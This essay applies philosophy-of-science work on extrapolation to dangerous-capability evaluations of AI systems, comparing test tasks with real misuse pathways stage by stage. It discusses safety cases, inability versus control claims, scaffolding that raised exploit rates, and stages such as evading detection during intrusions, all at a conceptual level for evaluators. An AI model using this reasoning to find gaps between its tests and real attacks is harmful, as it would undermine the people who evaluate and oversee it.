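# Comparing AI evaluation tasks with real-world misuse pathways, stage by stage

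## Why a test result does not carry over to a real attack by itself

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI system can do something seriously harmful or help a person do it. Common subjects include computer intrusion and biological weapons. AI companies, government institutes and independent research groups run these evaluations, often before a company releases a new system, and the results help them decide which safeguards the system needs.

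The evaluator sets the test task, which may be a list of technical questions, a simulated company network to break into, or a laboratory procedure that a volunteer carries out with an AI system's advice. Evaluators don't give volunteers dangerous pathogens, so biological evaluations in particular rely on proxy tasks, which are safe tasks that stand in for dangerous ones.

*Evaluating AI Evaluation* (Burden, 2024) argues that prediction is a core part of evaluation, because someone who calls a system fit for its purpose is forecasting how it will perform in cases the test did not include. In a misuse evaluation, the forecast is about an attack that has not happened, and it can enter decisions without much notice. Developers defend their systems with safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*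 (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) points out that safety cases often assume that if a system does not show a capability in evaluations, it probably cannot cause harm with that capability. Such a conclusion is an inability claim, which is a claim that a system cannot carry out a given route to harm or help someone else do so.

### Pathways and stages

A misuse pathway is the sequence of steps someone would take to cause harm. The target pathway is the real-world sequence that the evaluator is worried about, which involves real victims and defenders, unlike the test task.

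Analysts divide misuse pathways into stages. Lockheed Martin's "cyber kill chain", published in 2011 to help network defenders, has seven: reconnaissance, weaponization, delivery, exploitation, installation, command and control, and actions on objectives. OpenAI used five in its January 2024 study of AI help with biological threats: ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release.

To compare a test with a real attack, an evaluator needs to name the stage and also state what the attacker has when it begins and when it ends. For the exploitation stage in the Lockheed Martin list, one evaluator might give an AI system a program, its source code and the assurance that it contains a flaw, and ask the system to use the flaw. Another might give it only the running program. Both would report the result as exploitation, although the system with the source code and the hint had much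 less to do. A stage here therefore means one step of a pathway, together with its stated starting condition and result.

### The inference from test to attack

When an AI system completes a test task, the result by itself shows only that this system did this task with these tools and this much help. For safety, the relevant measure is uplift, the difference the system makes to a person's chance of success compared with the same person without it. A system can pass a hard test and add little uplift because the people likely to attempt the attack could already manage that step or would get stuck at another one. It can also add a lot of uplift despite failing the test, if attackers find a way of using it that the evaluator missed.

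Philosophers of science call the step from a test result to a real attack extrapolation. *What's (Successful) Extrapolation?* (Khosrowi, 2021) describes it as using evidence of an effect in a study population to infer something about a target population. The inference depends on assumptions about how the two populations relate, which must be supported partly by background knowledge and partly by additional evidence. In a misuse evaluation, the study population is the test, with its volunteers, simulated machines and time limit. The result is evidence about that setting only, so the evaluator needs other support for any assumption about how the setting relates to a real attack.

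How much support the assumptions need depends on the question. Khosrowi distinguishes between asking whether an intervention will have some effect in the target, whether it will have about the same effect as in the study, and how large the effect will be once all the differences between study and target are taken into account. The last question generally requires the strongest assumptions. An evaluator who concludes that a system would give attackers some help therefore has less to justify than one who concludes that it would double their chances of success.

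The obvious way to find out whether a test result carries over is to try it on the real target, which people in other fields can sometimes do. *Comparative process tracing* (Russo, 2009) describes the American auctions of broadcasting licences in 1993–94. Researchers tested several auction designs in the laboratory, the Federal Communications Commission used the chosen design in a real auction in 1994, and the outcome matched expectations.

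Evaluators of attack capabilities cannot confirm their results with a controlled trial of real attacks. Breaking into a company's systems without permission is a crime, and so is building a biological weapon. A proper trial would need one group to attempt mass harm with an AI system and another to attempt it without one. No ethics board could approve that, and a successful attempt would be the catastrophe that the evaluators hope to prevent. Records of real intrusions are important evidence, but they don't come from controlled comparisons of attackers with and without AI. A new system also has no record of misuse when its developer decides whether to release it.

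### Simple induction

One approach is to assume that a test result carries over to a real attack unless somebody knows of a reason why it would not. The philosopher Daniel Steel calls this simple induction in *Across the Boundaries* (2008). In AI evaluation, people can use it to argue for or against a risk. They might infer that a system that broke into a simulated network would also break into real ones, or that attackers would get no further with a system than without it because volunteers did not.

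This rule makes ignorance an advantage. Trott explains why in *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, a review of Steel's book. In a new field, people know little about the model (the thing they study) or the target, so they know of few differences between the two, and the rule lets them extrapolate most freely where they know least. Under this rule, an evaluator who had never read an incident report could extrapolate freely from a simulated network, while a colleague with ten years of experience responding to break-ins would think of many reasons to hesitate.

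Steel also objects, as Trott reports, that simple induction offers no guidance once someone suspects a relevant difference. Misuse evaluators will normally suspect one, because no simulated network matches a real one in every respect. Trott asks why we should presume similarity by default rather than difference. A cautious evaluator might respond by presuming that successes carry over and failures do not. That may be a sensible policy about which mistakes to risk, but it adds no evidence about whether the results carry over.

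Barnett and Thiergart show that neither success nor failure in a test reliably carries over to a real attack. They grant that a success shows the system can do at least what the test required. If a system correctly answers 60% of a standardized set of cybersecurity questions, it will probably score about the same on further questions from the set. But attackers do not draw their problems from the set, and Barnett and Thiergart say it is unclear how far a capability shown in one context will translate to another. Failures are an even weaker guide. In one case they cite, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of a benchmark's buffer overflow vulnerabilities, a common type of memory error. With new scaffolding, the software that surrounds a model and supplies it with tools, the same model exploited 71% on a single attempt and all of them when it had several.

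Researchers who test chemicals on animals have defended simple induction by arguing that their tests have been right before, so nobody needs to know why they work. *Evading Causal Disanalogy* (LaFollette and Shanks, 1996) examines that record. It cites a 1983 count in which long-term feeding or inhalation studies in rats and mice had identified only 12 of 26 known human carcinogens. In a 1988 count, rodents showed carcinogenic responses to 19 of 20 chemicals that probably do not cause cancer in people.

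These figures are old, and toxicology has moved on, but LaFollette and Shanks's main objection would hold even if the record were better. Past agreement between rats and people supports a prediction about the next chemical only if the earlier chemicals were representative of it. To know whether they were, a researcher needs the causal knowledge that the track record was supposed to replace. Close chemical resemblance is not enough, because one form of benzopyrene causes cancer in several species and another does not, although the two differ only in the arrangement of their rings. AI evaluators are in a worse position than the toxicologists, who could check rat results against a list of known human carcinogens, because no comparable record exists for AI-assisted biological attacks.

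### The extrapolator's circle

If evaluators cannot presume that a test resembles its target, they have to show that it does, which raises a problem Steel calls the extrapolator's circle. Extrapolation is useful only when people cannot learn enough by studying the target directly. To justify it, they must show that the model, here the test, resembles the target in the causally relevant respects. But it seems they could show this only if they already knew the causal relationship in the target, and then they would not need the model. LaFollette and Shanks had raised much the same dilemma for animal research, arguing that the evidence that would justify confidence in an animal model would also make the model less useful.

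Khosrowi (2019), in *Extrapolation of causal effects*, states the circle with a short chain. Suppose that in the study population X causes Y by way of Z:

X → Z → Y

To decide whether X also causes Y in the target, one checks whether the same mechanism operates there, with X leading to Z and Z leading to Y. But anyone who has established both links has already learned from the target alone that X causes Y there, so the original study is redundant.

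A misuse case fits the same pattern. Suppose evaluators ask people with modest skills to break into a simulated company network, and give some of them access to an AI system (X). In the test, the people with access more often gain control of an employee's computer (Z), and most participants who gain control go on to steal customer records (Y).

The system may not make the same difference against a real company, because the simulated network may have had no security staff watching it, or its software may have been easier to attack. To rule out such differences completely, the evaluators would have to know that the system helps real intruders take control of real employees' computers and that those intruders then get away with the records. But if they already knew this, they could have skipped the simulation. Khosrowi calls merely assuming it "extrapolation based on hope".

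In this example, the link from Z to Y is easier to establish than the link from X to Z. Intruders were stealing customer records long before they had AI systems, and investigators have learned a good deal about what happens after an intruder takes over an employee's computer. That knowledge applies as long as the AI system plays no part after the takeover, and testers can then concentrate on the link from X to Z. If the system also runs the later steps, the old cases are a less certain guide.

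### One judgement or several

The circle is hardest to escape when evaluators ask only whether the test as a whole is realistic. A simulated network may run exactly the software that a real company runs but have nobody on duty to notice an intruder. It would be fair to call that test "fairly realistic", but the label is useless if the conclusion depends on whether someone would have noticed. Russo also names Steel's second challenge for any account of extrapolation, the problem of difference, which is that the account has to work even though model and target differ. An overall verdict of "realistic" or "unrealistic" gives an evaluator no way to meet this challenge, because there will always be some difference.

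Different kinds of difference also call for different remedies. Khosrowi's 2019 paper distinguishes three levels. A relevant circumstance may be more common in one population, as when the test network has more out-of-date machines than most companies do. The same factor may have a stronger effect in one population than in the other. Or a causal link may exist in one and be missing from the other, as when the test supplies a password that no real attacker would have. An evaluator might correct for the out-of-date machines by surveying real networks, but a survey would not repair a test whose result depended on the supplied password.

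The alternative is to judge separately whether each stage works the same way in the test and the target, as far as the claim requires. If there is good reason to think it does, it counts as a shared stage. If the test and target plausibly differ in a way that could change the conclusion, it is a stage in doubt, and the evaluator looks for evidence about that stage of the real pathway. The idea comes from Steel's own answer to the circle, comparative process tracing, which compares a model with its target only at the stages where significant differences are likely.

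In the network example, the step from a flawed program to control of the computer that runs it may well be the same in the test and in a real attack. If the simulated computer has the same software and settings as a real one, it has the same flaw. The test may not match a real attack at the stage where an intruder must stay unnoticed long enough to reach the customer records. Investigators' records can help with this question, but they do not show how much the new AI system adds at the earlier steps, so the test is still useful. This roughly meets Khosrowi's requirement for any way out of the circle, which is that it must work with partial information about the target that would not be enough on its own to identify the effect.

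Separate judgements would also make disagreements easier to deal with. Two specialists who disagree about whether a test is "realistic" may not know what would settle the question. If they find that they disagree about how quickly companies detect intruders, they can check the figures. A test that is misleading about one stage may still be good evidence about another, so the evaluator can keep part of the result.

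Each judgement that the test and a real attack share a stage is a small extrapolation and needs its own reason. An evaluator who marks a stage as shared because no difference came to mind has gone back to simple induction. The division into stages can also mislead if it follows the route the evaluators had in mind but real attackers, or the AI system, would take another. Barnett and Thiergart warn of this for proxy tasks in general, since people outside the test have fewer constraints and may find approaches the evaluators never tried.

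## Comparative process tracing: the method and its critics

In Steel's method, the researcher first learns the mechanism in the model, or the steps by which the cause produces its effect. The researcher then compares the model with the target at the stages where the two are most likely to differ significantly. Steel adds, in a passage quoted in Williamson's *Establishing causal claims in medicine* (2019), that the more closely the mechanisms match at these stages, the stronger the basis for extrapolation.

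The first step uses process tracing, which reconstructs a causal path link by link. Khosrowi describes it as a search for distinctive marks, traces that should be present if a suspected mechanism is operating and preferably absent otherwise. For example, an investigator who suspects that an intruder used a stolen password might look for a login from an unfamiliar place while the password's owner was asleep.

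In the second step, the researcher has to decide where differences are likely without having examined the whole target. *Problems with using mechanisms to solve the problem of extrapolation* (Howick, Glasziou and Aronson, 2013) quotes Steel's answer: biologists can draw on what they already know about related mechanisms in similar organisms. For example, if a liver enzyme works the same way in every mammal examined so far, it probably works that way in people too, but if it varies between species, researchers need to check how it works in people.

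### Aflatoxin in rats, mice and people

Steel's main example concerns aflatoxins, toxins that moulds produce on spoiled food. Experiments had shown that they cause cancer in several animal species, although the strength of the effect varied widely. Liver cancer was also more common among people exposed to aflatoxin B1, a particularly potent type. Khosrowi explains that researchers could not simply attribute these cancers to the toxin, because hepatitis B, a leading cause of liver cancer, was widespread in the same populations.

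Animal experiments avoided that problem, but aflatoxin B1 was far more dangerous to rats than to mice, so researchers needed to know which animal better predicted its effect on people.

The body processes aflatoxin B1 in two phases. In phase I, enzymes convert it into another compound, called a metabolite. This step was similar in mice, rats and people. All three produced the same metabolite, though mice produced it fastest. In phase II, enzymes act on the metabolite and can make it harmless. Mice were extremely effective at this, while rats and people were not.

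Researchers also traced the metabolite's effects on DNA. In rat liver cells, it bound to guanine, one of the four bases of the genetic code, forming structures called DNA adducts. These cells then had unusually frequent mutations, in which adenine-thymine pairs replaced guanine-cytosine pairs. The same effect appeared in live rats and in cultures of other cells, including human cells. Rats given aflatoxin B1 also had these mutations in activated oncogenes, which are genes that can drive tumour growth, but rats given none did not.

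Steel concludes that the rat was the better model. A researcher who compared only phase I would have had no reason to prefer it, and might even have expected mice to be in greater danger because they produced the metabolite faster. Comparing each animal's overall resemblance to humans would not have helped either, because rats and mice are alike in most respects and the difference that mattered was in phase II.

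Toxicologists still study aflatoxin this way. The title of a 2025 review by Eaton, Williams and Coulombe calls species differences in processing aflatoxin B1 "primary determinants" of its relative power to cause cancer. The review appears in *65 Years On from Aflatoxin Discovery*, a collection of recent papers.

### Comparing at a bottleneck

If researchers had to check every stage in people, they would be back in the extrapolator's circle. Steel's way of avoiding this depends on the order of the stages. Khosrowi sets out the aflatoxin mechanism as a chain:

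C → X → A → Z → B → E → Y

C is exposure to aflatoxin B1, Y is cancer, and the letters between them stand for intermediate stages. Suppose that animals and people are most likely to differ at Z and E, and that E is a bottleneck stage, one that every route to the outcome passes through. Steel argues that comparing animals and people at E is then enough.

The reason is that if Z did not work in people, the chain would break there, and changing a person's exposure would not change E. So if researchers find that exposure does change E in people, no difference at X, A, Z or B can have blocked the effect. People may still differ from rats at Z, but not in a way that blocks the toxin's effect.

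The aflatoxin case shows why a late stage is informative. DNA damage comes after both phases of metabolism, so the amount of damage in a cell reflects how much of the metabolite phase I produced and how much phase II removed. A researcher can therefore measure the combined effect of both phases without studying each enzyme.

The comparison at E does not examine the last link, from E to Y. Researchers still need a reason to think this kind of DNA damage leads to cancer in people as it does in rats. They also need to be right that E is a bottleneck. If aflatoxin could cause cancer by a route that avoids E, called a bypass, finding no change at E would not show that people were safe.

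The same reasoning can apply to a misuse pathway. Suppose a company keeps its customer records on one machine, and evaluators want to know whether an AI system would help intruders steal them. Real companies differ from the test network in their email filters, staff training and software updates, and any of these might make the system less useful to intruders. If there were evidence that intruders with the system reach the machine more often than similar intruders without it, the evaluators would not need to examine each difference. A forgotten backup copy on another machine would be a bypass, because intruders could steal the records without reaching the first machine.

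In the misuse case, every intruder may have to reach the machine, but the AI system can affect the theft without affecting that stage. The system might be no help in reaching the machine but very helpful in copying the records out unnoticed. An evaluator who looked only at how many intruders reached the machine would then find no uplift, even though the system made theft more likely. Steel's shortcut therefore requires a bottleneck that both the attack and the cause's influence must pass through. If an AI system can assist at any stage, there may be no such bottleneck until very near the end.

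### What the comparison licenses

Steel states his conclusion as an "extrapolation theorem" about positive causal relevance, and Russo sets out the theorem in her review. On one reading of that term, X is positively relevant to Y if raising X from a baseline to any higher value within a given range raises Y above its baseline value. On a stricter reading, Y must keep rising as X rises.

The theorem assumes that X is a positive cause of Y in the model and that the mechanisms connecting them are "positively consonant", meaning that they do not push Y in opposite directions. X is then a positive cause of Y in the target population if and only if some members of that population have an undisrupted mechanism. A mechanism is disrupted when something blocks the effect. If X makes no difference to Y in some group, something has blocked every mechanism from X to Y in that group.

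The "at least some" condition is very easy to meet. Suppose that exposure to a toxin adds 10 percentage points to the cancer risk of anyone with an intact mechanism and nothing to anyone else's. The average risk rises by 10 points if everyone has the intact mechanism, but by only a hundredth of a point if one person in a thousand has it. In both cases, the theorem implies that the toxin is a cause of cancer in the population.

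For AI misuse, a successful comparison therefore supports the claim that a system would make some difference to some attackers. It does not establish how large the difference would be, which a company would usually want to know when deciding what safeguards to build. The consonance condition may also fail, because a system could give a novice good advice about one step and confidently wrong advice about the next. The overall effect would then depend on which influence was stronger.

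Russo also points out that several mechanisms can produce the same pattern of results, so showing that X affects Y in the target does not show how. The mechanism matters to anyone who wants to intervene. For example, evidence that a system helps real intruders would not show whether better email filters would stop them.

### Selection diagrams and reweighting

Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim, computer scientists who study causal inference, developed a related formal method. They start with a causal diagram, in which arrows run from causes to effects, and add a marker called a selection node pointing to each variable whose mechanism may differ between the study and the target. The result is called a selection diagram. Researchers can then use mathematical rules to determine whether and how they can calculate the effect in the target by combining experimental results from the study with observations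 of the target.

To leave a variable unmarked in a selection diagram is to assume that it responds to its causes in the same way in both settings. Readers of the diagram can see this assumption and ask for the evidence behind it.

In an invented example of the calculation, evaluators ask participants to complete one stage of an attack with an AI system's help. Participants succeed 80% of the time against weak defences and 20% of the time against strong ones. In the test, 90% of attempts face weak defences, but only 40% would in real attacks.

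The diagram has an arrow from the strength of the defences to success, and a selection node pointing to the strength of the defences because the mix differs. No selection node points to success. The rules then allow the evaluators to keep the two success rates from the test and replace the test's mix with the real one:

P\*(success) = P(success | weak) × P\*(weak) + P(success | strong) × P\*(strong)

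The asterisk marks a quantity in the real world, and the vertical bar means "given". This gives the following results:

| | Share facing weak defences | Share facing strong defences | Calculation | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test | 90% | 10% | 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 | 74% |
| Real attacks | 40% | 60% | 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2 | 44% |

The 44% figure depends on the success rates of 80% and 20% being the same in real attacks as in the test. The evaluators assumed this when they left success unmarked. The assumption would fail if "strong" defences in the test meant up-to-date software, while real companies with up-to-date software also tended to have staff watching for intruders. If real attackers succeeded against strong defences only 5% of the time, the overall figure would be 35%, and better data about the mix of defences would not reveal the mistake.

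Khosrowi raises this problem for economists who reweight the results of social experiments. In one of his examples, supplementary teaching makes schooling more effective in the study population because it helps students review the material. In the target population, students who receive it lose confidence and do worse because other students stigmatize them. Counting how many students in the target population receive the teaching would not help someone who assumed that it worked the same way there.

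He expresses the general point with a formula for the effect on Y of a unit change in X:

ΔY/ΔX = β + γW

Here β is the part of the effect that does not depend on circumstances, W is some circumstance such as teacher quality, and γ is the amount by which each unit of W changes the effect. Reweighting adjusts for a different W, but it gives the right answer only if β and γ are the same in both populations. The most direct way to learn γ in the target would be to vary both X and W there, but that would bring back the extrapolator's circle.

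The weights in the example should describe the defences that attackers would face, which may be very different from the defences that companies have on average. Attackers can look for weak targets, and if they do, weights based on a survey of all companies would understate their success rate.

The 44% is also only a success rate. To calculate uplift, the evaluators need the success rates of similar people without the AI system. Suppose these are 70% against weak defences and 5% against strong ones. In the test, overall success without the system is 63.5%, so the system adds 10.5 percentage points. With the real mix, success without it is 31%, so it adds 13 points. Attackers succeed less often with the real mix than in the test, but the system adds more to their success rate because, in this example, it helps most against strong defences.

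Reweighting estimates the size of an effect but assumes that the mechanism is the same in the target, and comparative process tracing can provide evidence that it is. Khosrowi considers combining the two but doubts that the statistical data economists prefer can support this when they are predicting the effect of an intervention nobody has yet tried in the target.

### Unknown mechanisms and missed routes

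Howick and colleagues, who come from evidence-based medicine, accept that knowledge of mechanisms sometimes helps with extrapolation but doubt that it does so reliably. One of their reasons is that people often believe they understand a mechanism when they don't.

Their main example is the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, or CAST. Doctors had a plausible argument that antiarrhythmic drugs would reduce sudden deaths in certain heart patients by suppressing extra heartbeats. CAST randomly assigned 1,827 people who had suffered heart attacks to receive one of these drugs or a placebo. After ten months, the investigators stopped the drugs because too many patients were dying. The drugs had activated a mechanism that nobody suspected, and 4.5% of the patients who took encainide or flecainide had died of arrhythmias or cardiac arrest, compared with 1.2% of those who took a placebo.

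CAST is a serious problem for bottleneck reasoning, though it does not directly test comparative process tracing. Howick and colleagues present it as a case in which people predicted an outcome from a mechanism, whereas Steel starts with an effect that researchers have already measured in a model. Anyone who treated extra heartbeats as the bottleneck between the drug and sudden death would have expected a benefit, but the drug was killing patients by another route. Howick and colleagues ask how researchers could know they had found the real bottlenecks and missed no bypass, and they say Steel does not explain how to tell when knowledge of a mechanism is sufficient.

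Williamson replies that researchers can sometimes establish that two mechanisms are similar without knowing the details of either. *Extrapolating from model organisms in pharmacology* compares comparative process tracing with three other strategies. Enumerative induction generalizes a result from cases already observed, phylogenetic reasoning uses the evolutionary relationships between species, and robustness reasoning depends on whether a result holds across different models.

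Evaluators can use these strategies when their knowledge is incomplete. For example, they could apply robustness reasoning by repeating a test on several networks built by different people in different ways. But the pharmacology paper also argues that an extrapolation is more reliable the more directly a strategy establishes that the mechanisms are similar, so these substitutes for direct comparison tend to be weaker. They also do not rule out a bypass, since the test networks may all give the same result because they all leave out the same route.

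### Effects that change outside the laboratory

A mechanism that researchers have identified correctly may still behave differently outside the setting where they studied it. In laboratory studies, the herbal remedy St John's wort increased the activity of enzymes that help the body process about half of all known drugs, including many steroids. It should therefore have lowered the levels of those steroids in people who took it. A clinical study suggested that it did not lower levels of androgenic steroids, presumably because another mechanism compensated. Howick and colleagues ask why laboratory findings about mechanisms should carry over to new settings more easily than clinical trial results do.

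Williamson answers that every kind of evidence has this problem. Clinical trials often exclude many of the people who will later take the drug, so their results need extrapolating too. This is fair, but it means that evidence about mechanisms must also be extrapolated, so an evaluator cannot take it as given.

On his own account, researchers must find a matching mechanism in the target and also rule out a counteracting mechanism strong enough to cancel the effect, which philosophers call masking. The pathologist Nikolai Anitschkow ran into this problem when he tried to show that dietary cholesterol causes atherosclerosis, the build-up of fatty deposits in the arteries. He had compelling evidence that cholesterol caused it in rabbits and that the relevant mechanism was also present in people. But cholesterol did not have this effect in rats and various other animals that are not herbivores,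 which suggested that something in those species counteracted it. People might have had the same protection, so Williamson thinks it was right not to treat Anitschkow's work as establishing the claim.

In a test of computer intrusion, the missing counteracting mechanism could be a company's security staff.

Human behaviour can also break a chain. In Tamil Nadu, India, a programme of nutrition education, health care and extra food reduced severe malnutrition by at least a third among children aged 6 to 24 months. Independent reviewers found little sign that a similar project in Bangladesh had any effect. Howick and colleagues explain that the children's biology was probably much the same in both places, but what happened before the food reached them differed. Families in Bangladesh often used it to replace other food or gave it to other household members. The project also advised mothers,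 although men did the shopping and, in some households, mothers-in-law made the decisions about food.

Comparing stages looks useful here, because anyone who asked who controlled the food might have foreseen the problem. Howick and colleagues warn that acting on the explanation could still do harm. If consultants had arranged to give food directly to mothers, relatives might have resented it and become abusive. The scenario is hypothetical, but it shows that comparing the original plan with the target does not automatically cover the revised plan.

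Steel recognizes a related difficulty in the social sciences, and Russo discusses it. Some interventions are "structure-altering", meaning they change the mechanism itself. An economic model may forecast well until a government acts on it and people change how they make decisions. Releasing an AI system that helps intruders might likewise lead companies to change their defences, and intruders would then adapt. A comparison that was accurate at release could therefore be wrong a year later.

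Howick and colleagues also object that mechanisms can behave paradoxically. Antiepileptic drugs can cause seizures as well as prevent them, and antidepressants can make depression worse. So even if two populations share a mechanism, it might not have the same effect in both. Williamson replies that only an understanding of the mechanisms can explain such effects, and that clinical studies are crucial for detecting them. These cases do not refute the theorem, because its consonance condition excludes mechanisms that push in opposite directions. But it is hard to know whether the condition holds in a particular case, and the examples suggest that researchers should not assume it does.

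### Whether the circle returns

The most important objection is that comparative process tracing does not escape the extrapolator's circle. Howick and colleagues illustrate this with the aflatoxin case. Steel cites a study that included people to establish that phase I metabolism was similar in rodents and people, and another study with human material to establish that people resembled rats in phase II. Howick and colleagues argue that once researchers have the human studies, they no longer need the rat studies. Appealing to bottlenecks does not help, in their view, because researchers would have to study the target to find the bottlenecks and to learn what happens after them.

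Khosrowi notes that Reiss (2010), in a review of *Across the Boundaries*, also questions whether the researchers in the aflatoxin case avoided the circle. A good deal of human evidence existed by then. Reiss cites two 1991 papers on mutations in human liver tumours, and Khosrowi adds that population studies found an association between aflatoxin and liver cancer that remained after researchers accounted for hepatitis B.

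But Howick and colleagues weaken their charge of redundancy by also complaining that the phase II study used human blood samples in the laboratory and did not measure clinical outcomes. A study of blood samples that records no cancers cannot show by itself that aflatoxin causes cancer in people. Human cells can show that people process the toxin much as rats do and that it can cause the same mutations, while the rat studies provide evidence that animals whose cells go through these steps develop tumours.

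A critic could then ask how anyone knows that the mutations lead to tumours in people. If researchers have to expose people to aflatoxin and wait, the argument is circular again. They may not have to, because general knowledge of human cancer can support this link without evidence about aflatoxin specifically. The argument then combines general knowledge about people with specific knowledge about rats, and neither would be enough alone.

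Williamson develops this idea into a general account. In the model, researchers can run good experiments to establish that the cause and effect are correlated and that a mechanism connects them. In the target, they may have some evidence about the mechanism but weak statistics or none. If they can show that the two mechanisms are similar enough, the causal result from the model becomes evidence for a correlation in the target. The partial evidence from each side strengthens the other, and researchers don't have to establish the causal claim in the target beforehand.

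His best example is the evaluation of benzo[a]pyrene by the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC). The agency found no human studies that measured both exposure to the chemical and relevant cancers. It found excellent animal experiments, a detailed account of the mechanism in animals, and excellent evidence that the human mechanism was similar. It concluded that benzo[a]pyrene causes cancer in people. This case is clearer than aflatoxin because the human evidence plainly could not have settled the question alone. It shows that experts do extrapolate this way, although an expert panel's verdict is not independent proof that the inference was correct.

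The circle objection therefore applies only to some uses of the method. An evaluator who could justify each link only by observing AI-assisted attackers in the real world would gain nothing from the test. But an evaluator who has incident records for the later stages and tests the earlier ones, as in the example of the stolen customer records, can learn from the test if there is reason to believe that the system's help would also be available in a real attack.

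### Extrapolation without tracing, and the value of finding differences

Guala (2010), in *Extrapolation, analogy and comparative process tracing*, makes a friendlier criticism. He considers Steel's method more detailed than earlier accounts that treat extrapolation as argument by analogy, but not different in spirit. Russo reports that Steel conceded the point about analogy, but she does not think this changes the basis of his project.

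Guala also suggests that researchers sometimes extrapolate successfully without tracing the process at all. His example, as Williamson describes it, is the auctions of oil leases in the Gulf of Mexico. According to Guala, researchers can treat large parts of such a mechanism as a "black box" if they have good reason to think the laboratory and real auctions share those parts. Williamson accepts this and treats comparative process tracing as only one way to establish similarity.

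For an evaluator, the disagreement is smaller than it first appears, because Steel's method already leaves stages unexamined when there is good reason to expect no significant difference. Guala's example suggests that the unexamined part can be very large. Similarly, an evaluator can know that two computers running identical software will respond identically to many inputs without understanding every line of the code. That conclusion then depends on the reason for believing that the software is identical.

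Pérez-González and Iranzo (2021), in *Assessing the role of evidence of mechanisms in causal extrapolation*, argue that extrapolation does not always require evidence about mechanisms. Researchers can sometimes use statistics and other background knowledge to find groups that respond differently to a treatment. They consider evidence about mechanisms highly questionable as support for an extrapolation (its positive role) but more trustworthy as a warning against one (its negative role).

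This asymmetry is justified because a researcher who wants to show that an effect will carry over has to rule out every important difference, including masking mechanisms that nobody has thought of, whereas one well-understood difference may be enough to stop an extrapolation. In another of Williamson's examples, IARC considered d-limonene, which causes cancer in male rats. A protein that only male rats have was responsible for the damage to their kidneys, so the agency did not extend the result to people. Howick and colleagues also accept warnings of this kind. Benoxaprofen, an anti-inflammatory drug, worked in trials with adults aged 18 to 65 but killed a significant number of elderly patients. The liver processes the drug, and doctors knew that frail elderly people have reduced liver function, so they should have suspected a problem.

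Negative conclusions, including claims that an AI system is unable to do something, can still be wrong when researchers have missed a route. For example, scientists had established by 1982 that DEHP, an industrial chemical, causes cancer in animals. In 2000, IARC lowered its rating of the danger to people because new evidence suggested that the chemical caused liver tumours in rats and mice by a mechanism that the agency considered irrelevant to humans. By 2011, researchers had much more evidence about the mechanism, including signs of other pathways, some of them relevant to people, and the agency raised the rating again.

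## Stating the claim and tracing what happened in the test

An evaluator comparing a test with a real attack should first write down the claim they want to support, because different claims depend on different stages. "The system is safe" is too vague. The claim should name the AI system and its safeguards, who would misuse it, and the outcome the attacker wants. It should also specify whether the system would be unable to help the attacker, able to complete the attack, or likely to improve the attacker's chances.

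In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) build an argument about cyber risk from "risk models", each of which combines a threat actor, a way of causing harm and a target. In their main example, a "technical non-expert" uses an AI system to find and exploit vulnerabilities in critical national infrastructure, such as the energy or water supply. This person might be a data analyst who knows little about security and has up to $1,000 and several weeks to spend. A well-resourced state, at the other end of their seven-tier scale, can spend up to $1 billion and work for years.

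The choice of actor affects how evaluators should run the test. The data analyst might only type questions into a chat window, but a state can train the system further on private data about vulnerabilities. If the system fails when evaluators use ordinary prompts, they learn something about whether the analyst could succeed but very little about whether the state could.

A system whose safeguards make it refuse to help during a test may still have the capability. Goemans and colleagues distinguish inability, where the system lacks a capability even without any safeguards, from control, where existing safeguards prevent the harm. Someone making an inability claim should therefore test a version of the system that rarely refuses.

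In their template, Goemans and colleagues define "uplift" as raising an attacker to the level of a higher tier. A system that tripled someone's chance of success from 2% to 6% would provide uplift in the usual sense, but it might not lift them a tier. The definition also leaves out attackers who become more productive without becoming more skilled. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge this and call for a framework that covers larger and more frequent attacks.

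### Which stages each claim depends on

Suppose an attack has several stages in a fixed order. Let p₁ be the attacker's chance of completing the first stage, p₂ their chance of completing the second once they have completed the first, and so on. Their chance of completing the whole attack is:

P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

None of these numbers is greater than 1, so P can't be greater than the smallest of them. If an attacker with the AI system has at most a 1% chance of getting through one stage, they have at most a 1% chance of completing the attack, however good they are at the other stages. An inability claim can therefore rest on a single stage.

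This works only if every route to the outcome passes through that stage, because the formula doesn't cover attackers who bypass it. The test must also have been no harder than reality at that stage. Real attackers may have better tools, more time or more attempts than the test allowed. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, someone who makes 200 attempts has about an 87% chance of succeeding at least once.

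The attacker must also have no other way of getting through the stage. Suppose an AI system can't copy files out of a network unnoticed, but the intruder already knows how to do it. The evaluator then can't infer from the system's failure whether it would help the intruder break in. The evaluator needs to know what the attacker can do with the system and any other available help.

A claim that a system can carry out a whole attack depends on every stage. A system may complete a simulated attack and still fail in reality because the simulation made one stage too easy. For each stage, the evaluator needs either a reason to think the test was no easier than reality or separate evidence that real attackers can get through. For example, if the system was given a program's source code, exploiting the program is weaker evidence of real-world ability, while failing to exploit it is stronger evidence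 that the system lacks that ability. The evaluator can also make a narrower claim, such as that the system can take over a computer running certain outdated software, and compare only the stages that claim covers.

Uplift claims compare two chances of success, so some stages can cancel out. Suppose a system helps people take over an employee's computer (stage 1) but doesn't affect their chance of stealing customer records afterwards (stage 2). The ratio of their chances with and without the system is:

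(p₁ with × p₂) / (p₁ without × p₂) = p₁ with / p₁ without

The evaluator can then estimate the ratio without knowing p₂, provided p₂ isn't zero and is the same for people with and without the system. It might differ, because the system may help less skilled people pass the first stage, who then do worse at the second. The invented figures below show how much this matters.

| | Takeover without → with AI | Theft after takeover, without → with AI | Overall without → with AI | Ratio | Difference |
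|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test | 10% → 30% | 50% → 50% | 5% → 15% | 3 | 10 points |
| Theft is harder for everyone | 10% → 30% | 5% → 5% | 0.5% → 1.5% | 3 | 1 point |
| Newcomers are worse at theft | 10% → 30% | 50% → 30% | 5% → 9% | 1.8 | 4 points |

In the second row, theft is much harder than in the test. The ratio is still 3, but the difference falls from 10 percentage points to 1, so an evaluator who wants to know how many more attacks would succeed can't ignore the later stage. In the third row, the people who would have got through anyway still have a 50% chance of stealing the records, while the newcomers have a 20% chance. Because the stages interact, even the ratio from the test is wrong.

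### Necessary tasks in safety cases

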